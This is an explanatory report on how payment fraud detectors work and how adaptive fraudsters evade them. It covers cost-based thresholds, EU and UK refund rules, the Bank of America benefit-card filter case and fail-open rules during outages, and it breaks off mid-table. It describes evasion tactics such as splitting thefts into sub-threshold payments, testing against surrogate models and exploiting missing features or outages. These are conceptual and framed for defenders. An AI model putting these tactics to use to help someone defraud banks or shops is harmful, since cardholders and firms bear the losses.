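# Adversarial robustness of fraud detectors in finance, retail and digital services

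## How an automated fraud check works and how it can be attacked

A fraud detector is the set of models and rules that a bank, shop or online platform uses to score the risk of a payment, order or account action and decide what to do with it. Card fraud cost $33.41 billion worldwide in 2024, according to *Payment fraud detection*, a guide from the online payment processor Stripe. There are far too many payments for people to check each one, so software makes most of the decisions, usually while the customer waits. Fraudsters who notice which attempts succeed and change the next ones to match are called adaptive attackers. A detector's adversarial robustness is how well it keeps catching fraud after these attackers have adjusted to it.

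### From the click to the decision

A customer orders a $400 camera from an online shop at 11 p.m. and clicks "pay". The shop's payment processor receives raw fields such as the amount, the time, the card and its country of issue, an email address, and the IP address of the customer's device. Because a $400 purchase is normal for some cardholders and suspicious for others, the processor also computes aggregated features, which are model inputs drawn from past activity, such as the number of charges the customer attempted in the last hour. In the rule language that Stripe's *Rules reference* documents, this count excludes the payment being checked, so it is 0 for the first attempt within the hour and 1 for the second.

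*ARMS* (2020), a paper on managing fraud rules, gives the usual formal description of an automated check. A model trained on past payments takes a payment's features x and returns a score ŷ between 0 and 1, typically the estimated probability P(y = 1 | x) that the payment is fraud. A rule system f(x, ŷ) then maps the features and score to an action. Stripe's detector, Radar, reports its score on a scale from 0 to 99. According to Stripe's *How we built it* (2023), Radar assesses more than 1,000 characteristics of a payment in under 100 milliseconds.

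The threshold is the score above which the detector blocks a payment, challenges the customer or sends the case to review. Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention* lists Radar's default thresholds as 65 for elevated risk and 75 for high risk. Radar blocks high-risk payments unless the shop changes the setting, but allows elevated-risk payments. A firm's best threshold depends on how much each kind of mistake costs it.

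Radar applies the shop's hand-written rules in addition to the model's score. It first runs any rules that request extra authentication, then the "allow", "block" and "review" rules in that order, and it stops if a payment matches an allow rule. So if a shop allows every payment under $10, Stripe processes those payments however high the model scores them.

The processor can now do one of four things with the camera order. It can refuse the order, or approve it and pass it on to the bank that issued the card. It can request a challenge, which is an extra check on the customer. For cards this is commonly 3D Secure, in which the issuing bank confirms the customer's identity, for instance with a one-time code. It can also place the order in review, which on Stripe's system means the customer pays as normal and a person at the shop looks at the order afterwards.

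The issuing bank has its own fraud detector, so it can still decline a payment that the processor has approved. *Credit card fraud detection system*, a chapter of the online textbook Fraud Detection Handbook, describes five layers in the bank's system. The terminal layer checks the PIN (where there is one), the card's status, the balance and the spending limit. Blocking rules then check the payment within milliseconds, using only the information in the payment request. A payment that passes both layers goes through. Scoring rules and a model examine the payment and its aggregated features only after it has gone through, so that the card can be blocked before the next fraud. In the last layer, human investigators phone cardholders about the most suspicious cases.

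Stripe's system uses the cardholder's history early enough that it can stop the first fraudulent purchase, whereas the handbook's design mostly uses it to stop the second. Banks accept this delay partly because refusing a genuine customer is so unwelcome. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) explains that real-time blocking favours few mistaken refusals over catching every fraud, and that investigators then take anything from a few minutes to several days to verify an alert. *Deep Q-Network-based Adaptive Alert Threshold Selection Policy for Payment Fraud Systems* (2020) describes a retail bank's process in which most alerts go to the customer's phone and unanswered ones go to specialists, who drop or postpone any they have no time for. The number of transactions that a firm can flag or review is its alert budget.

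### Transfers, orders and fake purchases

A bank transfer involves no shop or card terminal, so the account that receives the money matters more. *Evasion Attacks against Banking Fraud Detection Systems*, by Carminati, Santini and colleagues, studies systems whose raw fields include the amount, the time, the IP address and the recipient's IBAN (international account number). The bank converts these into counts, sums and averages over periods from an hour to thirty days, and records whether the customer has paid this recipient before. A transfer looks suspicious when it differs from that customer's own habits.

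A retailer can also act after a payment has gone through, because days may pass before the parcel leaves or the hotel guest arrives, and an investigator can cancel the order in that time. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (Tax, de Vries and colleagues, 2021), written by staff at the travel site Booking.com, therefore separates actions that block a customer's request from actions that follow without blocking it. Retailers' detectors cover fake accounts, account takeovers and the abuse of promotional offers as well as payments.

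Fraud on a marketplace can involve a valid payment. Sellers on Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform, have paid people to buy their products to raise the products in the rankings, and the platform's detector has to distinguish these purchases from real ones. *Securing the Deep Fraud Detector in Large-Scale E-Commerce Platform*, by Guo, Li and colleagues, describes the detector's inputs. Some of them count how often the buyer interacted with each product category over a past period, normally thirty days, for example by putting items in the cart or marking them as favourites. A hired buyer can change these counts just by browsing. It is much harder for the buyer to influence prices or the scores that the platform derives from past links between users and items.

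### Errors, and how late a firm learns of them

A false positive is a legitimate customer or transaction that the detector treats as fraud; in payments, it is also called a false decline. Recall is the share of frauds that the detector catches. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are fraud. Recall and precision can differ widely because of class imbalance, which means that one class of cases is much rarer than the other. Stripe puts fraud at about one payment in 1,000, and Carminati and colleagues give 0.1% to 1% as the usual range in banking data.

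Suppose a million payments include 1,000 frauds, and a detector catches 800 of them but also flags 1% of the 999,000 legitimate payments. Its recall is 80%, but it has flagged 9,990 legitimate payments, so its precision is 800 / 10,790, or about 7%. If it flags only 0.1% of legitimate payments, the share that Stripe reported for Radar in 2023, precision at the same recall rises to about 44%. Accuracy is not a useful measure here, because a detector that approved every payment would be right 99.9% of the time.

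All of these figures depend on knowing which payments were fraudulent, which nobody knows at the moment of decision. The true label often arrives as a chargeback, a card payment that the bank reverses after the cardholder complains. Tax and colleagues report that investigations take from minutes to days and that outside notices of fraud take days to weeks. A talk on Stripe's models, published by InfoQ, describes how this delay affects testing. A team tests its model on October's payments, is pleased with the result and begins to block every payment that scores above 50. By the time the model is in use, the test data are two months old. When a business complains on 10 January that the detector is turning away its known good customers, the team cannot tell from the October figures whether the complaint is right.

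Refused payments are a worse problem because they usually get no reliable label. A payment that never happened cannot lead to a chargeback, so the firm is left with only a suspicion of fraud. Tax and colleagues discuss one remedy, a control group, in which the firm approves a certain percentage of transactions regardless of their score and waits to see which are fraudulent. This gives the firm clean data but means knowingly letting some fraud through. Late and missing labels also affect the next version of the model, because firms retrain it on the labels they have.

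### The vocabulary of attacks

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies attacks on predictive models by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goal and knowledge. The table applies the main terms to payments and adds two that are common in fraud research.

| Term | Meaning | Payment example |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion attack | Shaping a fraudulent transaction so that a trained detector accepts it | A thief with a stolen card keeps each purchase to an unremarkable amount |
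| Poisoning attack | Feeding a detector misleading examples so that its next trained version is worse | A gang makes many small purchases that nobody disputes, and the next model treats the pattern as honest |
| Availability attack | Disrupting honest customers' timely and reliable use of the system | A flood of odd-looking orders leads the detector to refuse real buyers as well |
| White-box attack | An attack with full knowledge of the detector | A bank insider copies the model and its training data |
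| Black-box attack | An attack without knowledge of the detector's inner workings | An outsider sees only whether a payment goes through |
| Surrogate model | The attacker's own imitation of the detector, for testing transactions before submitting them | A fraudster trains a model on another bank's leaked data and discards every transfer that it flags |
| Adversarial training | Training a detector on manipulated frauds with their correct label | A bank alters copies of known frauds and adds them to its training data, still marked as fraud |

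Many attacks are gray-box, meaning they fall between white-box and black-box. For instance, a fraudster may know how a bank computes its aggregated features but not which model uses them. Full knowledge is rare outside the firm, and NIST gives worst-case testing as the main reason to study white-box attacks. Surrogate models work because of transferability, which means that an input that fools one model will often fool another trained on similar data.

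Evasion gets most of the attention in fraud research. Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection*, consider poisoning much harder to carry out, because large payment systems handle so many transactions a day that even a big group of fraudsters would struggle to inject enough to affect the model. They add that fewer might be enough if a firm retrains often and gives recent data extra weight.

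### Why attacks on image classifiers do not carry over

Most known attack methods come from image recognition. In the standard version, the attacker starts with a picture x that the classifier labels correctly and looks for an altered picture x_adv that gets a different label, while keeping the distance ‖x_adv − x‖ as small as possible. The attacker can set every pixel, see the whole input and often try thousands of variants on the model before the real attack, but almost none of this is possible with payments.

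The attacker controls very little. *FRAUD-RLA* (Lunghi, Molinghen et al., 2025) represents a transaction as x = ⟨x_c, x_k, x_u⟩, where x_c is the features the attacker can choose, such as the amount, x_k is those the attacker knows but cannot change, such as the card number, and x_u is those the attacker cannot see. Most of the transaction history belongs to x_u. A thief with a stolen card number does not normally know what the card's owner spent last week, and nobody outside the system knows how many frauds a given shop's terminal has had in recent days.

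Even an attacker who knows the history may be unable to use the image methods. These would return a set of aggregated features that the detector accepts, but a customer can only submit raw transactions. Carminati and colleagues point out that there may be no raw transaction that produces the desired set, because the features depend on one another. For example, a method might return $300 spent in the last day and $200 in the last seven days, which is impossible.

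In the 2025 paper, Lunghi and colleagues used simulated card data to test an attacker that imitated genuine payments against a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees. The best imitation got 86% of frauds through when the attacker could set every feature, and 26% when it could not set the card's and the terminal's histories. The same restriction gave a neural network much less protection against an attack that learned from each result, so it is not a reliable defence by itself.

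Practice also costs a fraudster money. An attacker can experiment on an image recognition system before the real attack, but every trial payment is itself an attempted fraud, on a card that cost money to steal or buy and that the bank may block. The fraud check's answers are also unreliable, as Lunghi and colleagues stress in the 2023 paper. An approved payment may still lead to a blocked card after an investigator reviews it. A result on one card is weak evidence about the next, which has a different history, and the firm may have retrained the model in the meantime. How much these obstacles protect the firm depends on the attacker's budget. Someone with an unlimited supply of cards could use each one once and avoid most of the difficulty, and the 2023 paper does not settle how many cards a realistic threat would need.

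Image attacks keep their changes small because an altered photograph has to look normal to people. Lunghi and colleagues argue in *FRAUD-RLA* that a fraudulent payment doesn't have to, because investigators see only the few transactions that the detector has already marked as suspicious. A fraudster can therefore use a strange combination of amount and hour, as long as the detector accepts it.

Cartella, Anunciação and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, took the opposite view. Fraud systems often include human checks, so the researchers designed attacks to avoid the fields investigators usually look at, and altered up to 64% fewer of these fields. The 2025 argument seems correct for a card payment that software approves in a tenth of a second with no later check, but it is weaker where staff review orders before delivery or a bank examines payments again after they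 clear.

All this makes it hard for defenders to judge the danger, and Lunghi and colleagues warned in 2023 that both underestimating and overestimating it are costly. A firm that relies on these obstacles for protection may have no defence when someone gets past them. If it hardens its detector against attacks that never come, it raises more false alarms and misses more ordinary fraud every day.

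## What a wrongly blocked customer costs and how that sets the threshold

How many false positives a firm can tolerate depends on what each one costs compared with a missed fraud. Suppose a shop receives an online order for a $100 pair of headphones. (Prices in this example and those that build on it are invented.) If the shop refuses a genuine buyer, it loses its $20 profit on the sale. Some refused customers never come back, so it also loses about $10 of future profit. The cost of blocking a good customer, Cb, is therefore $30. If the shop accepts a fraudulent order, it loses headphones that it bought for $80 and pays a $15 fee when the bank reverses the payment. The cost of accepting a fraud, Cf, is therefore $95.

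### The break-even rule

Let p be the probability that the order is fraudulent. Blocking it is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost of blocking is (1 − p) × Cb. The expected cost of accepting it is p × Cf. Blocking is the cheaper choice when

p × Cf > (1 − p) × Cb, or equivalently p > Cb / (Cb + Cf).

With Cb = 30 and Cf = 95, the shop should block orders whose probability of fraud is above 30 / (30 + 95), or 24%. It should accept an order with a one-in-five chance of being fraudulent, because turning away four good customers costs 120, while shipping to one thief costs 95.

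A bank that handles transfers has very different costs. If it stops a genuine transfer, the customer usually complains, confirms the payment and stays, so the mistake might cost $10 in staff time and goodwill. If it lets a fraudulent one through, it might have to refund $1,000. Its threshold is 10 / 1,010, or about 1%, so it should stop a transfer even when the odds are 50 to 1 that the customer is genuine. Both firms can also use a challenge, which usually costs less than a refusal when the customer is honest.

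The threshold depends only on the ratio between the cost of a wrongful refusal and the cost of a missed fraud. For a shop with no dispute fees and no repeat customers, wrongly refusing an order of price v with profit margin m costs the profit, m × v, while accepting a fraudulent one costs the goods, (1 − m) × v. The price cancels out, so the shop should refuse an order when its probability of fraud exceeds m. A grocer with a 3% margin should therefore refuse orders at a much lower probability of fraud than a seller of game credits, whose stock costs almost nothing to replace.

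The rule works only if the score is a true probability, meaning that 24% of payments scoring 0.24 turn out to be fraudulent. Many models rank payments well without meeting this condition, and a firm that uses one can find its threshold by testing different values on past data. *SecureBank* (2025), a proposed security design for banks, tried every score in a validation set as the threshold and chose the one with the lowest total cost, assuming that a missed fraud costs 50 times as much as a false positive. At that threshold the model caught 85 frauds, missed 13 and flagged 34 legitimate transactions, for a total cost of 34 + 13 × 50 = 684 units. The paper acknowledges that the ratio of 50 is an assumption, and a different ratio could have led to a different threshold.

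A single threshold also ignores the size of the payment. *Instance-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Learning for Detecting Transfer Fraud* (2020) sets a separate threshold for each bank transfer. In its cost model, the bank pays an administrative cost c for each transfer it investigates and loses the full amount A of each fraud it misses. If p is the probability that a transfer is fraudulent, investigating it is worthwhile when p × A > c, so the threshold for p is c / A. If c is $10, the threshold is 1% for a $1,000 transfer, 10% for a $100 transfer and 50% for a $20 transfer.

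This model leaves out the cost of annoying honest customers. *A Survey of Online Card Payment Fraud Detection using Data Mining-based Methods* (2020) describes card-fraud research that does the same, counting only the cost of contacting the cardholder for each false positive. If each wrongly delayed customer also cost the bank $30 in lost business, the threshold for the $1,000 transfer would rise from 1% to almost 4%.

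*FraudFox* (2026), a system for screening retail orders, includes the cost of investigating a genuine customer. This friction cost, f, is the future spending that the customer takes elsewhere or the coupon that the shop sends as an apology. An investigation is worthwhile when s × d × v > c + (1 − s) × f, where s is the probability of fraud, d the share of the price lost on an accepted fraud, v the price and c the cost of the investigation. If an investigation costs $5, friction costs $20 and a fraud loses 80% of the price, the shop should investigate a $400 camera order when the probability of fraud is above about 7%, and a $50 order when it is above about 42%. *FraudFox* rejects the simpler method of multiplying the price by the fraud score, because it would send nearly every expensive order to an investigator and keep genuine customers waiting.

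### Why the rarity of fraud matters

Suppose again that a detector catches 800 of the 1,000 frauds in a million payments (a recall of 80%), and that it also flags 0.5% of legitimate payments (its false-positive rate). It then blocks 4,995 good customers, more than six for every fraud it catches. The table shows what this result would cost the headphone shop and the bank.

| | Shop | Bank |
|---|---|---|
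| Break-even threshold | 24% | about 1% |
| Fraud losses avoided (800 × Cf) | $76,000 | $800,000 |
| Cost of blocking good customers (4,995 × Cb) | $149,850 | $49,950 |
| Net result | −$73,850 | +$750,050 |

The bank has an excellent detector, but the shop would be better off with none. To break even at the same recall, the shop would have to halve its false-positive rate to about 0.25%. In practice, it would raise the threshold and accept that some of the 800 frauds would now get through.

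These totals show whether a detector is worth having, but the right threshold depends on the payments closest to it. About 14% of the flagged payments in the example are frauds. That average includes obvious thefts, and payments that barely cross the threshold are less likely to be fraudulent. The bank may still want to lower its threshold, since even a 2% chance of fraud justifies a block given its costs.

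The cost of blocking legitimate customers also limits how much robustness each firm can afford. Suppose a hardened model resists attacks better but blocks another 0.1% of legitimate payments, or 999 customers. This costs the shop $29,970, about as much as 315 frauds. Only 200 frauds were getting through, so the shop would lose money even if the model stopped them all. The bank pays $9,990 and recovers it by stopping ten more frauds. The model could also pay for itself at the shop if adaptive attackers had already cut recall to 30%, because 700 frauds would then be getting through.

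### Alert budgets

Staffing, rather than cost, often sets the threshold. Suppose the bank checks a million transfers a day, 1,000 of them fraudulent, and its investigators can handle 500 alerts. Even a perfect detector would help them stop only half the frauds. In practice, the bank ranks the day's transfers by score and investigates the top 500, the last of which might have a 40% chance of being fraudulent. The working threshold is then 40%, well above the break-even threshold of 1%, and the bank lets through all the transfers that fall between the two.

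A wave of fraud raises the working threshold further. If 400 crude frauds score above 90%, investigators spend most of the day's reviews on them, and subtler frauds they would otherwise have examined go through. The bank can free investigators by blocking the highest-scoring cases automatically, but then nobody checks those decisions before they affect customers.

*PixSim* (2026), a simulator of instant-payment fraud in Brazil, compares such policies. When analysts made every blocking decision, they refused 240 legitimate transfers in 20 simulated days. Under a policy that added automatic blocks, the total was 404, though the automatic rule itself accounted for only 43 of them. Halving the number of alerts that analysts could handle cut the first total to 165 and the second to 127, because analysts reviewed fewer cases and so had fewer chances to decide wrongly. The lower limit also protected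 some fraudsters, whose transfers were less likely to be reviewed.

In the simulation, wrongful refusals of honest customers also rose by 5% to 14%, depending on the policy, when the mix of frauds shifted after the detector's training period. The researchers could find no Brazilian figure for the value of fraud stopped before settlement, and they warn that the simulator's absolute numbers are probably optimistic. Its comparisons between policies are more useful.

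For very small payments, human review of individual transactions makes no sense at any threshold. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026) tests fraud detection on payments by AI agents, which had a median value of $0.007. At an assumed $1 per review, the detector cost 7.2 times as much to run as the payments it protected were worth, and at $0.10 per review it cost 1.3 times as much. With the same error rates, review would stop being the main cost once the typical payment reached about $0.50. *Agentic Commerce Bench* concludes that below that level, a person should review an agent once enough evidence has built up against it, but should never review a single payment.

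### The room below the threshold

A firm accepts payments below its threshold, including many it knows to be risky, so an adaptive attacker only has to keep a payment's apparent risk below that level. At the headphone shop, an order with a 23% chance of being fraudulent is accepted. The bank's 1% threshold is much stricter, but only if the bank has the staff to enforce it. Thresholds that depend on the amount are most lenient for small payments. A bank that uses the c / A formula with a $10 administrative cost accepts a $20 transfer with a 49% chance of fraud, so a thief benefits from splitting one large theft into many small ones.

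Attackers who keep their orders below the blocking threshold also make the scores wrong. Suppose 10,000 of the shop's orders score 20%, and 2,000 of them are fraudulent. Accepting them all costs 2,000 × $95 = $190,000, while blocking them all would cost 8,000 × $30 = $240,000, so the shop should accept them. Then fraudsters learn to place 1,000 more orders that also score 20%. Now 3,000 of 11,000 orders are fraudulent, or 27%. Accepting them all costs $285,000, while blocking them all still costs $240,000, so the shop should block the whole group.

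The shop cannot know this until the chargebacks arrive weeks later. If it then lowers its threshold, it turns away 8,000 good customers to stop 3,000 thieves, and the thieves can adjust again. The break-even rule's main weakness against adaptive attackers is that it treats the probability of fraud at each score as fixed, although the attackers can change it.

### How many good customers firms turn away

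Firms know the cost of a missed fraud (Cf) fairly well, since most frauds eventually lead to a chargeback or a refund. They know much less about the cost of blocking a legitimate customer (Cb), because they can rarely establish reliably whether a refused payment was fraudulent.

*Solving the "false positives" problem in fraud prediction* (2017) reports a widely repeated 2015 estimate from the market research company Javelin Strategy & Research that wrongly blocked sales came to $118 billion, while real card fraud cost $9 billion. The comparison exaggerates the problem, because $118 billion is the value of the sales and a shop loses only the profit on them. At a 20% margin, the lost profit would be about $24 billion, and less if some customers paid another way. The estimate is also more than ten years old.

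The 2017 paper's calculation has a similar problem. The paper estimates the financial effect of raising a detector's precision from about 12% to 41% on 1.85 million transactions. This reduces the number of genuine payments flagged for each fraud caught from 7.6 to 1.4, a large improvement for customers. The paper calculates the cost of false alarms by adding up the full amount of every wrongly flagged transaction, which overstates a card issuer's loss because the issuer earns only a small fee on each purchase. But the paper also notes that a refused customer may switch to another issuer's card, and the first issuer then loses the fees on later purchases too.

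*Doing good by fighting fraud* (2021) provides more direct evidence. It introduces Daredevil, a tool that asks customers to verify their payment card, and reports a three-month field test in a large international app. The app flagged 12,474 payments as suspicious and sent them all to Daredevil, which passed 7,612. Only 12 of those led to chargebacks, so about 61% of the flagged payments appear to have been genuine. Blocking them all would have turned away some 7,600 good customers to stop at most 4,874 frauds.

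The tool's developers ran this test, so they had an interest in showing that the tool was needed. They acknowledge that some victims may never have reported the fraud, which would make the number of genuine payments a little too high. But the app's operator did not share data on how many of the 4,862 blocked payments were genuine, and any that were would raise that number.

Stripe's much smaller figure of 0.1% is compatible with this finding because it is a share of all legitimate payments, not of flagged ones. A vendor can therefore truthfully advertise a low rate while its clients deal with complaints because a large share of the flagged payments were legitimate.

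Neither number measures how many refused customers leave for good. This is the hardest part of Cb to estimate, because a shop seldom learns why someone stopped buying. It also has a large effect on the threshold, so a firm that has never measured it could defend very different thresholds. The headphone shop's threshold would be 17% if a refusal lost it no future profit, and 46% if a refusal lost it $60 of future profit instead of $10.

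### How the law changes the two costs

Card networks and governments decide who pays for a fraud, which changes Cf. Under the card networks' rules, the shop usually bears the loss when a cardholder disputes an online purchase as fraudulent. If the issuing bank confirmed the customer's identity through 3D Secure, the loss usually passes to the bank. For the headphone shop, this might reduce Cf from $95 to $5 of paperwork, which raises its break-even threshold from 24% to 86%. Most of the incentive to refuse the order then moves from the shop to the bank.

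EU law requires banks and payment processors to authenticate most online payments with two independent factors, such as a password and the customer's phone. They can skip this step for payments they assess as low-risk, as long as their overall fraud rate is low enough. A provider that loses at most 0.13% of the value of its online card payments to fraud can skip authentication on low-risk payments up to €100. The limit falls to 0.06% for payments up to €250 and to 0.01% for payments up to €500.

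Under these limits, one more fraud can cost far more than the amount stolen. Suppose a processor handles €1 billion of online card payments a quarter, of which the middle limit allows €600,000 to be fraudulent. If attackers push fraud to €650,000 a quarter for two quarters in a row, the processor loses this exemption for payments between €100 and €250. Customers making those payments then face the extra step, and the processor's clients lose the ones who give up. New EU payment rules keep the exemption and add detail on how to apply it, according to a summary published by Mondaq.

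For bank transfers, Cf depends largely on whether the customer authorised the payment. If a thief made the transfer, an EU bank has to refund the money by the end of the next business day. *Payment services* (2026), a press release from the EU Court of Justice, describes a ruling of 15 October about a Polish customer who entered her login details on a copy of her bank's website and lost about €700. Her bank refused a refund, arguing that she had been grossly negligent. The Court ruled that the bank had to refund her first and could try to recover the money afterwards if it could prove gross negligence. A bank can withhold the refund only if it has reasonable grounds to suspect the customer of fraud and reports those grounds to the authorities. For these thefts, Cf therefore includes the whole amount from the start.

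Victims who send the money themselves, for example because a caller convinced them their savings were in danger, have had much weaker protection. Customers in Ireland bore €84 million of the €112.7 million lost to payment fraud of all kinds in 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Irish Central Bank Calls for Payment Safeguards as Fraud Losses Rise* (2026). When the customer bears the loss, a bank that considers only its own costs has little reason to stop the transfer.

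Since 7 October 2024, UK banks and payment firms have had to reimburse eligible victims of authorised push payment fraud, in which a fraudster tricks someone into making a transfer (Regulation Tomorrow, 2026). The sending and receiving firms share the cost. The regulator reduced the maximum from £415,000 to £85,000 per claim after the industry objected, The Paypers reports.

If a bank doesn't refund a £1,000 scam, missing it might cost the bank £40 for handling the complaint (Cf). If wrongly blocking a customer costs £10 (Cb), the bank should stop transfers with a fraud probability above 20%. If the sending and receiving banks must each refund half, the sending bank's Cf rises to £540 and its threshold falls to about 2%. The receiving bank, which previously lost nothing, now stands to lose £500, which gives it a reason to watch for accounts that collect stolen money.

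The Payment Systems Regulator, which wrote the rule, commissioned the consultancy Frontier Economics to evaluate it. Frontier Economics' *Payment scam policies reduce fraud and improve consumer protection* estimates that losses on the UK's Faster Payments transfer system fell by about 21%, or £73 million a year. The regulator adds that firms with the most fraud before the rule improved the most, as one would expect if the cost of refunds drove the change.

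However, the regulator paid for this review of its own policy, and payouts have since grown. Plenitude Consulting's *PSR Publishes Q1 2026 APP Scams Reimbursement Dashboard* (2026) gives a figure of £72.6 million for the first quarter of 2026, the highest since the rule began. The lower losses also don't show how many genuine transfers the banks delayed or refused to achieve them. At a 2% threshold, banks could delay up to 49 genuine customers for each fraud among the transfers that only just cross it.

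The EU is moving in the same direction, though less far. Its planned Payment Services Regulation would make a bank refund customers tricked by a fraudster posing as that bank. According to The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026), the customer has to tell the bank promptly and report the fraud to the police, and the bank then has 15 business days to pay or explain its refusal in writing. It can refuse if it has objective reasons to suspect fraud or gross negligence by the customer. The rule does not cover fraudsters who pose as a relative, a police officer or an investment adviser.

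The regulation would also make it harder to block a payment. Under the agreed text from the Council of the EU (2026), a bank needs objectively justified reasons to refuse a suspicious transfer, and an unusual payment is not sufficient by itself. This could affect detectors considerably, because many look mainly for departures from a customer's habits. A bank would need another sign of fraud, such as a link between the recipient's account and earlier frauds.

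The bank would also have to give the payer specific reasons for a refusal, unless another law forbids it, and for instant transfers it would have to do so within ten seconds. The explanation would help honest customers, but fraudsters could also learn from it. The receiving bank would have to return the money if the evidence of fraud is "clear and incontrovertible". If it failed to, the payer would not bear the loss, and the burden of proof would be on the bank.

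None of this was law in early December 2026. Berryman (2026), in *Two EU sites, two clocks*, reports that the Council adopted its position on 29 October by 27 votes to 0. Parliament's economic committee approved the text on 1 December, and the final vote was due on 14 December. Most of the regulation would apply 21 months after it enters into force. In April, Clifford Chance expected it to start applying in the first half of 2028 (*Impact of PSD3*, 2026), but adoption has taken longer than the firm assumed, and autumn 2028 is now the earliest realistic date.

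### Bank of America's fraud filter

A firm that counts only its own costs will block too many people when those people cannot easily leave. In 2020, 12 US states paid unemployment benefits on prepaid debit cards run by Bank of America. The pandemic had put millions out of work, and over the summer the bank received a surge of reports from cardholders that someone had taken money from their accounts. Some reports were genuine, and others were fraudulent attempts to get a refund. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Consent Order* (2022) describes how the bank responded. The bank settled without admitting or denying the findings.

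Until September 2020, staff could investigate a report by comparing the location of the transaction with the cardholder's home or habits, looking at cash machine footage or contacting the cardholder. On 28 September the bank introduced an automated filter with three indicators. If a report matched any of them, the bank rejected the claim without further investigation and froze the account. The cardholder could neither withdraw the benefits already in the account nor receive new ones.

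The bank had reason to expect mistakes. In an internal presentation that month, it acknowledged that identifying fraud would require a detailed review of specific accounts, which the volume of claims made "unmanageable". The bank had more claims than its alert budget allowed, so it took investigators out of the decision.

Customers found it very hard to reverse a freeze. In California, the bank generally told them to prove their identity again through the state's employment agency, but it had not warned the agency about the filter. The agency had about 1,400 staff for an average of 6.7 million calls a week in July 2020, and in August it was resolving 1% of calls. The bank did not mention in its rejection letters that it had also frozen the account. Some people went months without their benefits, and the CFPB lists evictions, foreclosures and car repossessions among the effects.

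The bank also ran the filter on old cases and reversed refunds on more than 11,000 Californian claims that its staff had already investigated and paid. From March 2021 it replaced the freezes with blocks that customers could lift by verifying their identity, but it continued to reject claims on the filter's results alone until 8 June. By then it had used the filter to deny about 188,000 claims from people the CFPB counts as wrongly treated.

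In July 2022 the CFPB fined Bank of America $100 million. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2022), which supervises national banks, fined it another $125 million. Both regulators ordered it to compensate customers. A spokesperson quoted in PYMNTS's *CFPB Fines Bank of America $100M Over Alleged Unlawful Account Freezing* pointed to the responsibility of the states that had hired the bank.

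The fines come to about $1,200 for each of the 188,000 claims, before compensation. This figure is rough because the OCC's penalty also covered other failings, but it shows how much the bank could have underestimated Cb. A bank that puts Cb at $10 and Cf at $1,000 blocks when the probability of fraud is above 1%. If it adds $1,200 to Cb for the expected penalty, its threshold rises to 55%.

The CFPB also prohibited the bank, regardless of cost, from rejecting these cardholders' claims or freezing their accounts solely because of an automated filter.

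## Time limits, outages and what happens when the fraud check fails

A firm can apply its threshold only if the detector returns a score in time. Card payments allow a few seconds at most, so every firm also needs a rule for payments that its detector has not scored. An adaptive attacker may find that rule much easier to get past than the detector.

### How long a fraud check can take

After a customer taps a card, the payment request typically takes less than 300 milliseconds to travel through Mastercard's network to the issuing bank, including the time Mastercard needs to add a risk score, according to *What AI builders can learn from fraud models*. PYMNTS's *Mastercard Says New AI Model Ups Fraud Detection by 20%* reports that the model that refines the score takes under 50 milliseconds. Mastercard's *AI-powered decision management is key for the security of global payment ecosystems*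 describes thousands of business rules that run in tens of milliseconds, while several models examine each transaction in parallel.

The issuer has a little longer. Some companies issue cards through a processor but make their own approval decisions, and the processor waits a limited time for their answer. The limit is 1.5 seconds in Slash's *Authorization webhook overview*, two seconds in Stripe's *Issuing real-time authorizations*, three in FINCI's *Webhook handling* and four in Increase's *Real-time decisions*. A company using Increase must fetch the payment's details, decide and reply within the four seconds, and Increase does not resend lost requests.

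Much of the work in a fraud check is looking up the customer's past activity. Suppose a detector needs 40 aggregated features and each takes 5 milliseconds to fetch. Fetching them one after another takes 200 milliseconds. Fetching them all at once takes about 5 milliseconds, but the detector has to wait for the slowest lookup. If one lookup in 100 is slow, about 33% of payments (1 − 0.99⁴⁰) will have at least one slow lookup.

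The firm can avoid the wait by scoring the payment without the late features, but this creates a weakness. If the system replaces a missing count of recent charges with zero, the tenth attempt on a stolen card looks like the first.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/886* (2024) sets a legal deadline for instant transfers in euros. The money must reach the recipient's account within ten seconds at any hour of any day, and the payer must learn within ten seconds whether it has arrived, as the European Parliament's *Ensuring euro money transfers arrive within ten seconds* explains. Ten seconds is plenty of time for a model to run, but both banks have to fit their checks into it. Because transfers continue through the night, banks also have no quiet period in which to take a detector offline for maintenance.

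### What the time limits exclude

These limits are all too short for human review, which takes minutes at best. They also discourage the use of features that are slow to compute, which the Fraud Detection Handbook's design computes only after the payment has gone through. With an instant transfer, the money has already reached the fraudster's account by then, though the later check may protect the customer's next payment.

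Deep neural networks can run within the time limits for payment checks. Stripe's Radar has relied solely on one since mid-2022 and still returns a result within a tenth of a second. Very large models, and methods that run a model many times on each payment, are harder to fit within these limits. If one run takes 5 milliseconds, 100 runs in sequence take half a second. That is short enough for a card issuer with a four-second limit, but too long for a card network that scores payments in 50 milliseconds.

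Each additional check also makes late answers more likely. Bridge, a card provider whose payments depend on blockchain transactions, tells clients to think carefully before adding their own real-time check, because the delay may cause more time-outs and declined payments. It recommends adding one only if its built-in controls are not enough.

Firms can move some slow checks outside the time limit. For example, a company that issues cards through Stripe can decline a suspicious payment and have a text message sent to the cardholder, who can confirm the purchase and try again. Cardholders can take as long as they need to reply, although some will give up and use another card.

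### Failing open, failing closed and backup rules

A system fails open if it accepts payments when the fraud check returns no result, and fails closed if it refuses them. FINCI declines a payment when it receives no valid response in time. Slash and Stripe let each client choose what happens. Stripe is also previewing a feature, Autopilot, that decides using simple rules agreed in advance.

Suppose the headphone shop's detector goes down for an hour and 100,000 orders arrive, 0.1% of them fraudulent. As before, a blocked good customer costs the shop $30 and an accepted fraud costs $95. If the shop accepts every order (fails open), it lets through 100 frauds and loses $9,500. If it blocks every order (fails closed), it turns away 99,900 good customers and loses $2,997,000.

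The table compares these results with those of a backup rule that catches half of all frauds and wrongly blocks 1% of good customers. It also includes the bank from the earlier example, where the two mistakes cost $10 and $1,000. In the attack columns, frauds in the hour rise from 100 to 10,000, while genuine payments stay at 99,900.

| | Shop, normal hour | Shop, attack | Bank, normal hour | Bank, attack |
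|---|---|---|---|---|
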